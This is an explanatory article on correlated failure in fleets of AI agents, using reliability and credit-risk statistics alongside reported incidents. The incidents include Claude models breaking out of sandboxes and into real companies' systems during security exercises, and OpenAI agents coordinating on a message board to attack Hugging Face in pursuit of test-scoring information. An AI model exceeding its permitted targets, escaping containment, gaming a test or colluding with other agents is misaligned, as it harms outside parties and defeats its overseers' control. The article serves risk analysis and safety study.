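# Independent and correlated failure in fleets of AI agents

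## What is the difference between independent and correlated failure?

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out tasks by reading files, running commands, sending messages and checking the results, often for hours without a person approving each step. Companies usually run thousands or millions of copies of the same model side by side, each on its own job and each with a small chance of doing serious damage. Failures are independent if the chance that one copy does damage is the same whether or not another copy has. They are correlated if a copy is more likely to fail when another has failed. An average failure rate does not distinguish these cases, as two imagined fleets show.

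Two hypothetical fleets each have a million agents, and each agent looks after one customer's database. In the steady fleet, about ten agents a day destroy their databases, with no pattern to the failures. In the sudden fleet, nothing goes wrong for years, but about once a decade the agents destroy 36,500 databases in one afternoon. Both fleets lose an average of ten databases a day, and in both a customer's chance of losing her data over ten years is a little under 4 percent. A customer who cares only about her own data therefore has no reason to prefer either fleet.

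Anyone who watched the two fleets for a year would still probably choose the sudden one. The steady fleet would have lost some 3,650 databases. If the sudden fleet has a one-in-ten chance of its bad afternoon in any given year, it has a 90 percent chance of losing no databases in one year and a 73 percent chance of losing none in three. A tester who divides failures by tasks gets a fair estimate of the steady fleet's failure rate within weeks, but gets zero for the sudden fleet until it fails. The steady fleet's engineers also have ten new failures a day to study, and its customers keep backups because they know someone who needed one. The sudden fleet's engineers have no failures to study, and with each quiet year it gets easier to justify dropping a safeguard that never seems to catch anything.

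### What copies share and where they differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes agents as systems designed to pursue goals, often set by users in ordinary language, using tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent's language model from its "scaffolding", the ordinary software that supplies its tools and memory and lets it communicate with other agents.

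The model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. It is a neural network, made of simple processing units in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. After that, they normally stay fixed until the developer ships a new version.

An instance is one running copy of a model. All instances of a model use identical weights, so they share any weakness that training left. Ten thousand human clerks may have read the same manual, but they grew up differently, so a weakness in one is not necessarily present in the others.

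Instances differ in their context, which consists of their instructions, the files they have opened, the results their tools returned and their own earlier steps. They also differ by chance, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two instances with the same context can therefore diverge after a sentence or two, and one may delete a file that the other leaves alone.

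Shared weights lead copies of a model to fail together only when something triggers a shared weakness in many contexts at about the same time. Suppose a model mishandles one unusual date format. Every instance has that weakness, but if the format appears in a few customers' files on scattered days, only a few instances fail at a time and the fleet's failure rate stays steady. If a popular accounting program switches to that format in an overnight update, thousands of instances meet the trigger on the same morning, even though the weights and the weakness have not changed. The customers may belong to hundreds of unconnected firms, so it makes sense to count as one fleet all the instances that might fail together, whoever runs them.

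### Common cause and contagion

The accounting update in that example is a common cause, a single condition that raises the chance of failure in many instances at once. The instances need no contact with one another. Reid and colleagues give an imagined case from banking. Five agents, all adapted from one base model, guard against fraud by doing different jobs, such as monitoring transactions, scoring risk and checking compliance. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents let their transactions through, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree.

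In contagion, failure passes from one instance to another through messages, files or a shared environment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, includes a small demonstration of how errors spread. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5, an older model, then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles and, after each rewrite, tried to answer the questions from the new text. It answered about 96 percent correctly at the start, but under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Both models are long out of date and a current one would surely do better, but the mechanism, in which each rewrite starts from the mistakes of the one before, is not specific to them.

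The two routes to joint failure need different remedies. Cutting the messages between the five fraud agents would stop them from talking one another into an error, a problem that Reid and colleagues call conformity bias, but it would not remove the blind spot they share. Experiments can tell the two routes apart by keeping agents from seeing one another's work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* found that joint failure persisted under that condition, so contagion alone cannot explain its 2026 measurements.

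In practice, the routes to correlated failure can combine, since a common cause may make a few instances fail and their output may then mislead the rest. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, applies the same division to agents that become harmful partway through a task. Bad ideas may spread from agent to agent, or a feature of their shared environment may trigger harmful behavior in all of them. Anderson's example of a shared environment is a single code repository where a large share of an AI company's agents may be working on any given day.

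The failure correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how strongly the failures of two instances are related. It ranges from 0, when one instance's success or failure is unrelated to the other's, to 1, when both always succeed or fail together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper on when adding agents improves a team's answers, calls values near 1 "near-perfect groupthink".

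A value of ρ far below 1 can still describe a disaster. In the sudden fleet, ρ is only about 0.04, because most of the million databases survive even on the bad afternoon. But on a day when one customer has lost a database, any other customer's chance of having lost one too is 3.65 percent, which is 3,650 times the average daily chance of one in 100,000. In the steady fleet, one customer's loss would not change the chance for any other customer.

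### How the concern entered AI safety writing

The best-known early statement is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on how AI might go badly without a single machine suddenly seizing power. The first half describes society slowly losing control because automated systems optimise what is easy to measure. The second half describes a breakdown. As automated systems run more of the economy, law enforcement and government, society reaches a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

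Christiano expects the failure to begin during a period of strain, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems misbehave in response to a local shock. Their misbehaviour worsens the shock, which pushes more systems into conditions unlike any in their training. Those systems fail too, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. In the terms above, the shock is a common cause and much of what follows is contagion.

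The essay also suggests how a good record can mislead, as it does for the sudden fleet. Christiano suspects that people will not mount an expensive response until they have had a clear warning, and points out that if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. Their success would then remove the evidence that a larger failure was possible. Christiano offers no data for this conjecture about institutions, but the arithmetic of rare joint events also suggests that a record without large failures is weak evidence that they can't happen.

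Christiano said that none of the essay's concerns were new, and Hammond and colleagues cite work by Maas from 2018 on the need for protection against correlated failures. Hammond and colleagues add an economic reason to expect the problem. Leading models cost so much to build that few organisations can make them, so a great many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and share failure modes, security holes and biases. The overlap extends beyond copies of one model, because developers train on much the same data and increasingly on text that other models wrote. Hammond and colleagues note one countertrend, the arrival of newcomers able to build competitive models cheaply. They also conclude that a system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm across the network it belongs to.

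The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, says that agents using the same base model or the same tools "may also exhibit correlated failures", but that empirical evidence "for such failures in deployed systems remains limited". It expects the risk to grow as systems of many agents become more common. It treats errors that spread from agent to agent separately from the effect of a shared model. The caution about evidence was fair at the time. Experiments and incidents have since added a good deal of evidence, although the most striking incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents jointly broke into another company, took place during an evaluation and not in ordinary commercial use.

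### Why agents need not seek power

The second half of Christiano's essay is mainly about influence-seeking systems, which behave well during training and early use because good behaviour wins them a larger role. Once society is too fragile to recover from a joint failure, these systems have more to gain from holding power after the catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano says the key difference from an ordinary accident is that the systems survive, so people would afterwards face capable systems that they could probably not get rid of.

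A narrower claim, which is not Christiano's, is that agents can fail together without being influence-seekers. In a hypothetical case, every agent in the database fleet is told one night to move a customer's data to a new server before morning. The hosting company has just changed a setting, which causes a safety check to block the last step. A careful agent would stop and ask. But this model's training rewarded finished tasks slightly too much, so an instance that meets the block looks for a way around it, finds one, and deletes the original data before the copy is complete. Thousands of instances with the same weights meet the same block that night. None of them has sent a message to another, and none has any aim beyond finishing the job.

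Real models have shown the disposition in this story. Anthropic's alignment assessment (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. It identifies recklessness as a recurring fault, defined as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". The company found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise. In one of the four cases, separate runs of the same exercise attacked the same real target. Milder versions appear in system cards, which developers publish about a model's testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), monitoring caught misbehaviour in less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses, again in service of the user's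 task rather than an independent goal.

That last figure is an average, so it is consistent with a fleet that fails steadily or one that fails all at once. The single instances in security exercises are evidence of the weakness in the story, but they don't prove that one trigger would reach thousands of agents in ordinary use, so the common trigger is still an assumption.

Anderson concludes from cases like these that a model may be unsafe to deploy even if it shows no sign of pursuing a hidden goal consistently across situations. Developers sometimes cite the lack of such signs as evidence of safety, which is a reasonable response to concerns about schemers, AI systems that wait for a signal to defect together. But the model could still have a fault that appears only in a particular context, and many instances could fail together if they can enter that context at once. Anderson grants that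 correlated failures of this kind are less dangerous than coordinated scheming, but holds that AI companies and outside evaluators still underestimate them.

That concession seems right, and it means the narrower claim supports only part of Christiano's conclusion. Reckless agents with no plans of their own have no reason to resist being switched off the next morning, unless shutdown would interrupt an unfinished task. Whether 36,500 customers get their data back would then depend mostly on backups and on how many restorations the company's staff can manage at once.

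## How does a small failure rate turn into tail risk across millions of actions?

An action with a chance p of causing a failure has a chance 1 − p of passing without one. If N actions are independent, these chances multiply, so all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each action fails independently with a probability p of one in a million, 3 million actions produce three failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 95 percent. A million agents reach 3 million actions after taking three each. N can count instances, tasks or single actions, but independence is less likely to hold for the actions of one instance, which share a context, than for instances working on separate jobs.

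Real requests also differ in risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each request its own probability of drawing a harmful output from the model, then multiply the chances of a harmless one in the same way. They point out that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day, so a model can pass every test and still misbehave in use. To forecast that risk, they measure how likely each test request is to produce the harmful output, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is likely to produce a harmful output.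 The method assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in testing. An overnight change that alters thousands of requests at once, like the accounting update described earlier, would break that assumption.

### The count of failures under independence

The number of failures, K, follows the binomial distribution if the N actions are independent and equally risky:

P(K = k) = [N! / (k!(N − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(N − k).

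The last two factors give the chance that one particular set of k actions fails and the rest succeed, and the fraction in front is the number of such sets. The mean of K is Np. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is Np(1 − p), and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

When N is large and p small, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answers from a single number, the expected count λ = Np:

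P(K = k) ≈ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

With three failures expected, the chance of none is 5 percent and the chance of ten or more is about 0.1 percent.

A fleet of 100,000 instances, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, averages ten failures a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and 92 percent of days have between 5 and 15 failures. A day with 20 or more happens a little more than once a year. The chance of 30 or more on a given day is about 2.5 in 10 million, or one such day in roughly 11,000 years.

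The daily number of independent failures also becomes more predictable, relative to its mean, as a fleet grows. The standard deviation divided by the mean is about 1/√(Np), or 32 percent for this fleet. A fleet a hundred times larger would average 1,000 failures a day with a standard deviation of 32, or 3 percent of the mean. Its operator could staff a repair desk for 1,100 cases a day and almost never exceed that capacity.

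### What a small correlation does to the variance

Let X₁ be 1 if the first instance fails and 0 if it does not, and so on for the others, so that K is the sum of all the X's. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, where covariance measures how far two quantities move together. Each X has variance p(1 − p). By the definition of correlation, each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). There are N instances and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

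Var(K) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

In *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori give this formula and mention work on correlated failure in animal litters, storage servers and loan portfolios.

The bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. The number of pairs grows with the square of the fleet size, so in a large fleet even a tiny ρ can dominate the variance. For 100,000 instances, a ρ of 0.00001 doubles it. At that ρ, when one instance has failed, another's chance of failing rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, which nobody watching a few instances would notice. The standard deviation of the daily failure count is 3 if failures are independent, 32 at a ρ of 0.001, and 100 at a ρ of 0.01.

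Adding instances also stops reducing the total's relative variation once (N − 1)ρ is much larger than 1. The standard deviation then grows in proportion to N, as the mean does, and their ratio settles near √(ρ(1 − p)/p). Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, derive the equivalent result for large portfolios of loans that all depend on one economic factor. The loss that a bank has, for example, a 1 percent chance of exceeding grows in proportion to the number of loans, so a bigger portfolio brings no further diversification.

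### A failure rate that is itself random

Describing a bad day requires a model of the whole distribution of failures, not just its variance, and the usual choice is a mixture model. On any given day, all instances fail independently at the same rate, Q, which varies randomly from day to day with average p. Q varies with the state of the economy in Frey and McNeil's setting, while in a fleet of agents it might vary with a software update, an unfamiliar file format or an outage at a service that many agents use.

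The correlation follows in two steps. On a day with rate Q, two given instances both fail with probability Q², so over all days they both fail with probability E(Q²), the average of Q². Subtracting p², the value under independence, leaves the variance of Q as their covariance. Hence

ρ = Var(Q) / [p(1 − p)].

If Q never changes, ρ is 0 and the count is binomial again. If Q is always either 0 or 1, ρ is 1 and the whole fleet succeeds or fails together.

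The best-known mixture is the beta-binomial, in which Q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Then p = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). Elmore (2020), in *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables*, credits the idea to Skellam in 1948 and describes its long use in studies of birth defects in laboratory animals. Littermates share genes and an environment, so a toxic dose tends to harm many fetuses in one litter and few in another. Analysts who ignore this correlation within litters overstate the precision of their results.

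In a common-shock model, Q takes a few separate values instead of following a smooth curve. Lindskog and McNeil (2003), in *Common Poisson Shock Models*, trace such models to reliability engineering, where one event may destroy several components, and apply them to insurance. In their example, French windstorm losses average five a year and German losses six, so an insurer expects 55 losses over five years. If no storm can cause losses in both countries, the variance is also 55. If some storms can, the mean stays at 55, but the variance rises to 85 when each country's loss from a given storm is independent of the other's, and to 95 when the two are as closely linked as possible. The increase is modest because a storm can cause at most two losses, whereas a shock to a fleet can reach tens of thousands of instances.

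### Why interchangeable copies fit this description

A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that a mixture is close to unavoidable for interchangeable copies. Outcomes are called exchangeable if relabelling them changes no probability. In a group of three instances, for example, "only the first fails" must be as likely as "only the third fails". Copies of one model meet this condition if they receive tasks without regard to their serial numbers, however strongly their failures are correlated.

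Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, states the result for an endless exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. There is always a probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for any N members of the sequence, the chance that a particular k of them fail and the others do not is

∫ q^k (1 − q)^(N − k) dμ(q).

The expression inside the integral is the formula for independent failures at rate q, and the integral averages it over all rates, weighted by μ. For the fleet, μ is the distribution of Q.

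Suppose a share Q of a huge fleet fails today. Because the copies are interchangeable, the failures are equally likely to fall on any set of instances of that size. Inspecting a hundred instances is then like drawing a hundred balls from an urn in which a share Q is red. Each draw barely changes the mix in a huge urn, so the hundred outcomes are almost independent, each with chance Q of failure. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* gives a limit on the error of this approximation. For 100 instances out of 100,000, a suitable mixture of independent trials gives every event's probability to within 0.4 percentage points.

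De Finetti's theorem can fail for small groups. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) gives the example of two variables, exactly one of which equals 1, with each equally likely to be that one. They are exchangeable, but no mixture of independent, identically distributed variables can produce them, because such a mixture never makes correlation negative. Two agents competing for a file that only one can open would behave this way. Elmore therefore warns that applying the theorem to a finite group requires assuming, with no way to verify it, that the group belongs to an infinite exchangeable sequence. The assumption seems mild for software, since an operator can nearly always start another copy.

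Even when a fleet's instances are interchangeable, its days are not. De Finetti's 1928 paper, which Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*, excludes cases where order matters, such as rainy days, which come in spells, or a marksman who improves with practice and then tires. A fleet's history resembles the rainy days, because a new model version or a lasting fault can shift the failure rate for weeks. Instances are also not interchangeable if some handle email and others manage databases. Frey and McNeil deal with the equivalent problem in lending by sorting borrowers into groups. Borrowers within each group are interchangeable, and the default rates of all the groups depend on the same factor.

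The theorem also leaves open why Q varies. If someone draws balls one at a time from an urn of red and black balls, returning each with another of the same colour, every red draw makes the next one more likely to be red, which is a simple form of contagion. Yet the number of red balls drawn in N draws has a beta-binomial distribution, as it could if all the draws shared one probability of red, set at random beforehand. Daily failure counts alone therefore cannot distinguish contagion from a common cause.

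### A shock hidden in the average

In this example, the 100,000 instances again average ten failures a day, of which 9.5 are independent and 0.5 come from a common shock. The shock has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring on any day, and when it does, each instance has a 50% chance of failing. It therefore causes about 50,000 failures once every 100,000 days on average, or half a failure a day.

Each instance still fails with probability 1 in 10,000 a day, but ρ is now about 0.025. The bracket in the variance formula is therefore roughly 2,500, and the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 158. No one would ever see a day that differs from the average by about 158 failures, however. Ordinary days still bring around ten failures, and nearly all of the variance comes from one day in 100,000. The chance of such a day in a given year is about 0.4 percent. If failures were independent,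 a day with even 30 failures would be expected about once every 11,000 years.

A year of records would almost certainly miss the shock, which has a 99.6 percent chance of not occurring in 365 days. Without it, the daily counts look like Poisson data with a mean and variance near 9.5. An analyst who put those counts into the variance formula and solved for ρ would typically conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that ρ is below about two in a million. The true value is more than 10,000 times larger. She also could not tell that her average was half a failure a day too low, because the same records are her only source for the true average.

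Her data set covers 36.5 million instance-days, but its effective sample size for estimating the shock's probability is only 365, because on each day the shock either strikes the whole fleet or does not. A century of records would have only a 31 percent chance of including a shock, and it would take about 820 years of records to raise that chance to 95 percent. No fleet will run unchanged for that long, so the evidence about such a shock has to come from somewhere other than the failure log.

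### Equal averages, equal correlations, different tails

Even if the operator knew the true ρ, she would still not know how bad the worst days are. A beta-binomial model with the same p of 1 in 10,000 and the same ρ of 0.025 has an α of about 0.0039 and a β of about 39. The table compares how often each kind of day would occur if days were independent of one another.

| Failures in one day | Independent | Common shock | Beta-binomial |
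|---|---|---|---|
| None | once in 60 years | once in 37 years | 354 days a year |
| 30 or more | once in 11,000 years | once in 270 years | 5 or 6 days a year |
| 1,000 or more | effectively never | once in 270 years | about once a year |
| 40,000 or more | effectively never | once in 270 years | once in 5 billion years |

All three fleets average ten failures a day, and the two correlated ones have the same standard deviation. But the beta-binomial fleet has no failures on 97 percent of days and an average of about 330 on the rest. Its operator would discover the correlation within months. The common-shock fleet is steadier from day to day and has a far worse extreme. Elmore reports a related complaint from the statistician Anthony Kuk that the beta-binomial often puts much of its probability at the ends of the range, so counts near the average can be very unlikely, and that it tends to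 understate the risk of at least one failure.

Common shocks of different sizes can also produce the same ρ. If a shock occurs with daily probability s and takes down a share f of the fleet, ρ is roughly sf²/p. A shock that takes down 5 percent of the instances with a daily chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a ρ of 0.025, the same as the original shock, and so does one that takes down the entire fleet with a daily chance of 1 in 400,000. If the independent failures are adjusted to keep the average at ten a day, the smaller shock causes about 5,000 failures every two or three years, and the larger one causes 100,000 about once every 1,100 years.

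Hisakado and colleagues show the effect with 30 variables. They plotted three correlated models, each with a failure probability of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3, and called the profiles "drastically different". They also describe a "binomial plus" model, in which a rare event makes every variable fail at once. With a failure probability of 0.1 and the same correlation, this model gives a 3.2 percent chance that all 30 fail together, while the beta-binomial model gives about 0.02 percent.

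Knowing ρ does at least limit how often much of the fleet can fail at once. In the 100,000-instance fleet, p and ρ together fix the average of Q² at about 2.5 in a million. On a day when half the fleet or more fails, Q² is at least a quarter, so such days cannot be more frequent than about 1 in 100,000. The shock in the example is almost exactly that frequent, while a fleet with the 5 percent shock has the same ρ but practically no chance of losing half its instances in a day. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) calculates such bounds for loans with default probabilities from 0.03 to 26.6 percent and compares them with the figure from a beta mixture.

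Frey and McNeil were less concerned about which mixture to use. They compared four with equal p and ρ, including the beta and one built from a copula, a formula for joining separate probabilities into a joint one. The four diverged only beyond the 99th percentile, and they concluded that for practical purposes the choice is "of minor importance" once p and ρ are known. That is fair for the models they tested, but all four have tails that thin out smoothly, with no isolated lump of probability far from the rest. In a fleet checked daily, the count passes the 99th percentile three or four times a year, so an operator who worries about an event once in decades needs the part of the curve where even these four models differ. According to Frey and McNeil's analysis, the tail of the losses in a large portfolio is essentially the tail of the distribution of Q. In the shock fleet that tail is a single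 lump at one half, and its location can't be estimated from the counts on ordinary days.

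## Do copies of one model fail together?

On any given day, the failure rate Q of a fleet of copies depends on how many copies meet a condition that triggers failure, and on how often the model fails under that condition. The copies' tasks and surroundings determine how many of them meet the condition, and the model's weights determine how it responds.

Let r(c) be the probability that the model fails in context c. All copies have the same weights, so r(c) is the same for each, but each copy samples its outputs independently. The probability that two copies in contexts c₁ and c₂ both fail is therefore r(c₁)r(c₂), and as the contexts vary, the covariance of the copies' outcomes equals the covariance of r(c₁) and r(c₂). If the contexts are unrelated, that covariance is zero, even if the copies share a serious weakness.

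Copies' failures are correlated when r varies widely between contexts and the copies' contexts change together. Suppose a model fails with probability h when it meets a certain trigger, and never otherwise. On rare days the trigger reaches a share g of the fleet, and on all other days it reaches no copies. On a trigger day, a share gh of the fleet fails, and ρ is also about gh. A tester can estimate h by showing the model the trigger many times, but can't find g by testing the model alone, because g depends on things like how many customers use the same accounting program.

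Random sampling keeps most copies from failing together only if h is well below 1. If h is 0.9, nine in ten of the copies that meet the trigger fail, even though each copy's output is sampled separately. Even a low h can cause many failures in a large fleet. If 100,000 instances meet a trigger with an h of 1 percent, about 1,000 of them fail, compared with ten on an ordinary day in the fleet of the earlier examples.

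Long tasks also raise h. If each step has a 2 percent chance of including a harmful action, independently of the others, a run of 100 steps has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. Most copies would therefore do some damage, though they would take different routes and do it at different times.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its security incidents shows a very low overall rate but a high rate under particular conditions. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, or records of a model's reasoning and actions, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that showed some. Anthropic found only the four incidents mentioned earlier, which involved seven runs. All seven were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model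 was told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but the scanned set is not a fair denominator. Anthropic deliberately included training episodes and many tests unrelated to security, and about 98 percent of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. In an earlier search, the company checked only about 141,000 transcripts, from security tests in which it believed the model could have got online. It found three of the incidents, or six runs, which is about one in 23,500. That rate is nearly 3,000 times the first, and even the smaller set presumably includes many runs in which the model had no reason to look beyond its assigned target.

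Four of the seven runs were repetitions of one exercise, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then came across a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account. All four runs mistook the same real company for the fictional one, even though random sampling could have led them in different directions at each action. The model also found accounts on the company's system with names like "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left these behind, and they could have made the site look more like part of the exercise.

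To study the behaviour more systematically, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious software package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. The rate was 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both later models.

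Anthropic advises caution about these percentages, with good reason. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. That was correct in the simulation but had been wrong on the real internet. It is also unclear how often ordinary work combines an impossible task with vague limits. Judging by these figures, though, sampling would help little if many copies did meet such conditions together. If 100,000 instances of Mythos 5 met them on one day and behaved as they did in the simulation, about 18,000 would do nothing severely harmful. With Mythos 5.1 the number would be about 67,000, but the other 33,000 would still be a common shock.

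Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and other safeguards are active. But it found a related weakness outside security work when it tested models on software engineering, data and operations tasks. The models could not finish these tasks without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

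A single training decision may have affected this disposition in every copy of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with and one without a few tasks designed to teach it to accept a legitimate obstacle and stop. Employees found the version without the tasks much more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now says that removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

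### Replaying the moment of decision

A more direct way to estimate h is to stop a recorded run at a chosen moment and let the model continue from there many times. All the continuations have the same weights and begin from the same context, so they first diverge through sampling. Anthropic did this with three of the incidents and edited the context to see what would change the outcome. The table gives the share of replays in which the model stopped or left the real target alone.

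| Model and moment | Context | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, during its attack on the real company | Unchanged | 31% |
| | Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 77% |
| | Operator's note forbidding access | 100% |
| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | Unchanged | 0% |
| | Reminder of permitted targets, three turns earlier | 40% |
| | The same reminder, immediately before | 90% |
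| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | Unchanged | 5.5% |
| | Opening thought that the situation is real | 100% |
| | Opening thought that the internet is simulated | 0% |

When the context was unchanged, most replays went the same way, although of the 69 percent of Opus 4.7 replays that touched the company's site, about 48 percentage points only read from it. The replays started partway through runs that had already gone wrong, so they measure how similarly copies behave after reaching such a point, and are weaker evidence of how many fresh copies would reach it.

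A single run can be misleading evidence of a model's judgement. In its original run, the internal research model recognised a real company's name, declared it out of bounds and stopped its attack, but only 5.5 percent of replays from that moment backed off within ten actions. Anthropic points out that a low chance of stopping at any moment may still add up over a long run. If every further stretch of ten actions had the same independent 5.5 percent chance, about half the runs would stop within roughly 120 actions. If a run's successive decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

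One line of text could change h from near zero to near one, but only if the model treated the line as relevant. Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, so a registration record showing an established business made almost no difference, but a lack of permission did. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the system was real raised the share of Mythos 5 replays that acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share that acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though 22 percent of replays still looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

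A message that reaches every copy could therefore stop a fleet's shared behavior as well as trigger it, if it arrives at the right time. The reminder to Mythos 5 lost more than half its effect within three turns. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue. If so, copies that have begun the same course of action would also become harder to stop as they continue.

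### The attack on Hugging Face

The instances in Anthropic's incidents worked alone. In July 2026, a much larger group of OpenAI agents communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant them to be isolated, but about 1,200 used a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

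The participation rate depends on which agents one counts. The 700 agents that took part were at most 3.5 percent of the total of at least 20,000, but 58 percent of the 1,200 on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined, although Wijk and colleagues note that some may have taken part only briefly.

Impossible tasks explain why so many agents were looking for help at once. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the ExploitGym programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. The test's developers did not intend this. Agents with such a task tended to look for ways to cheat, which led some of them to the board. But an impossible task was clearly not enough by itself, because if OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, at least 6,000 agents had one, five times as many as ever used the board.

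Shared weights help explain why agents in that position behaved alike. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of a single research model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents set up two message boards about five hours apart. The agent that started the second, far busier board did not know about the first, so copies had evidently come up with the same idea without discussing it.

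Contagion best explains when the agents joined in. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part before one confirmed a working way to read files on a Hugging Face server. The share then rose rapidly to over 90 percent. During those hours, the messages the agents could see changed, while their weights and assigned tasks stayed the same. The investigators also had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the test's scoring, 25 as having an assignment from another agent and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not check the labels in detail, but the pattern suggests that the board gave most agents a new way to pursue a goal they already had.

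Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade. The 90 percent figure therefore probably overstates how readily a randomly chosen copy would respond to the same messages. Anderson also reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more willing to defer to others. If so, the copies' shared weights made all of them more susceptible to contagion.

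Nobody has rerun the incident without the board or with a different model in the same role, so no one can assign each cause a percentage. The closest test is Anthropic's simplified simulation, which gave models an exercise they could not complete honestly and a discoverable message board with notes from other agents on how to attack Hugging Face. None of the eight production Claude models attacked. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, attacked in 38 percent of runs. Because the scenario was the same, the difference must come mainly from the weights. An impossible task and a persuasive message board seem to be dangerous only when the model is disposed to respond to them.

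### Errors that differ from run to run

The best evidence that copies often fail in different ways comes from a study of ordinary mistakes, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). *The Hot Mess of AI* divides a model's error on a task into bias, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong result, and variance, the scatter between repeated attempts. Error is squared bias plus variance, and the share that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

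The researchers generally gave each question to the same model at least 30 times. The questions came from GPQA (a science test), MMLU (a general knowledge test), and a set of questions about AI safety. They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. All of these are well behind the systems of late 2026.

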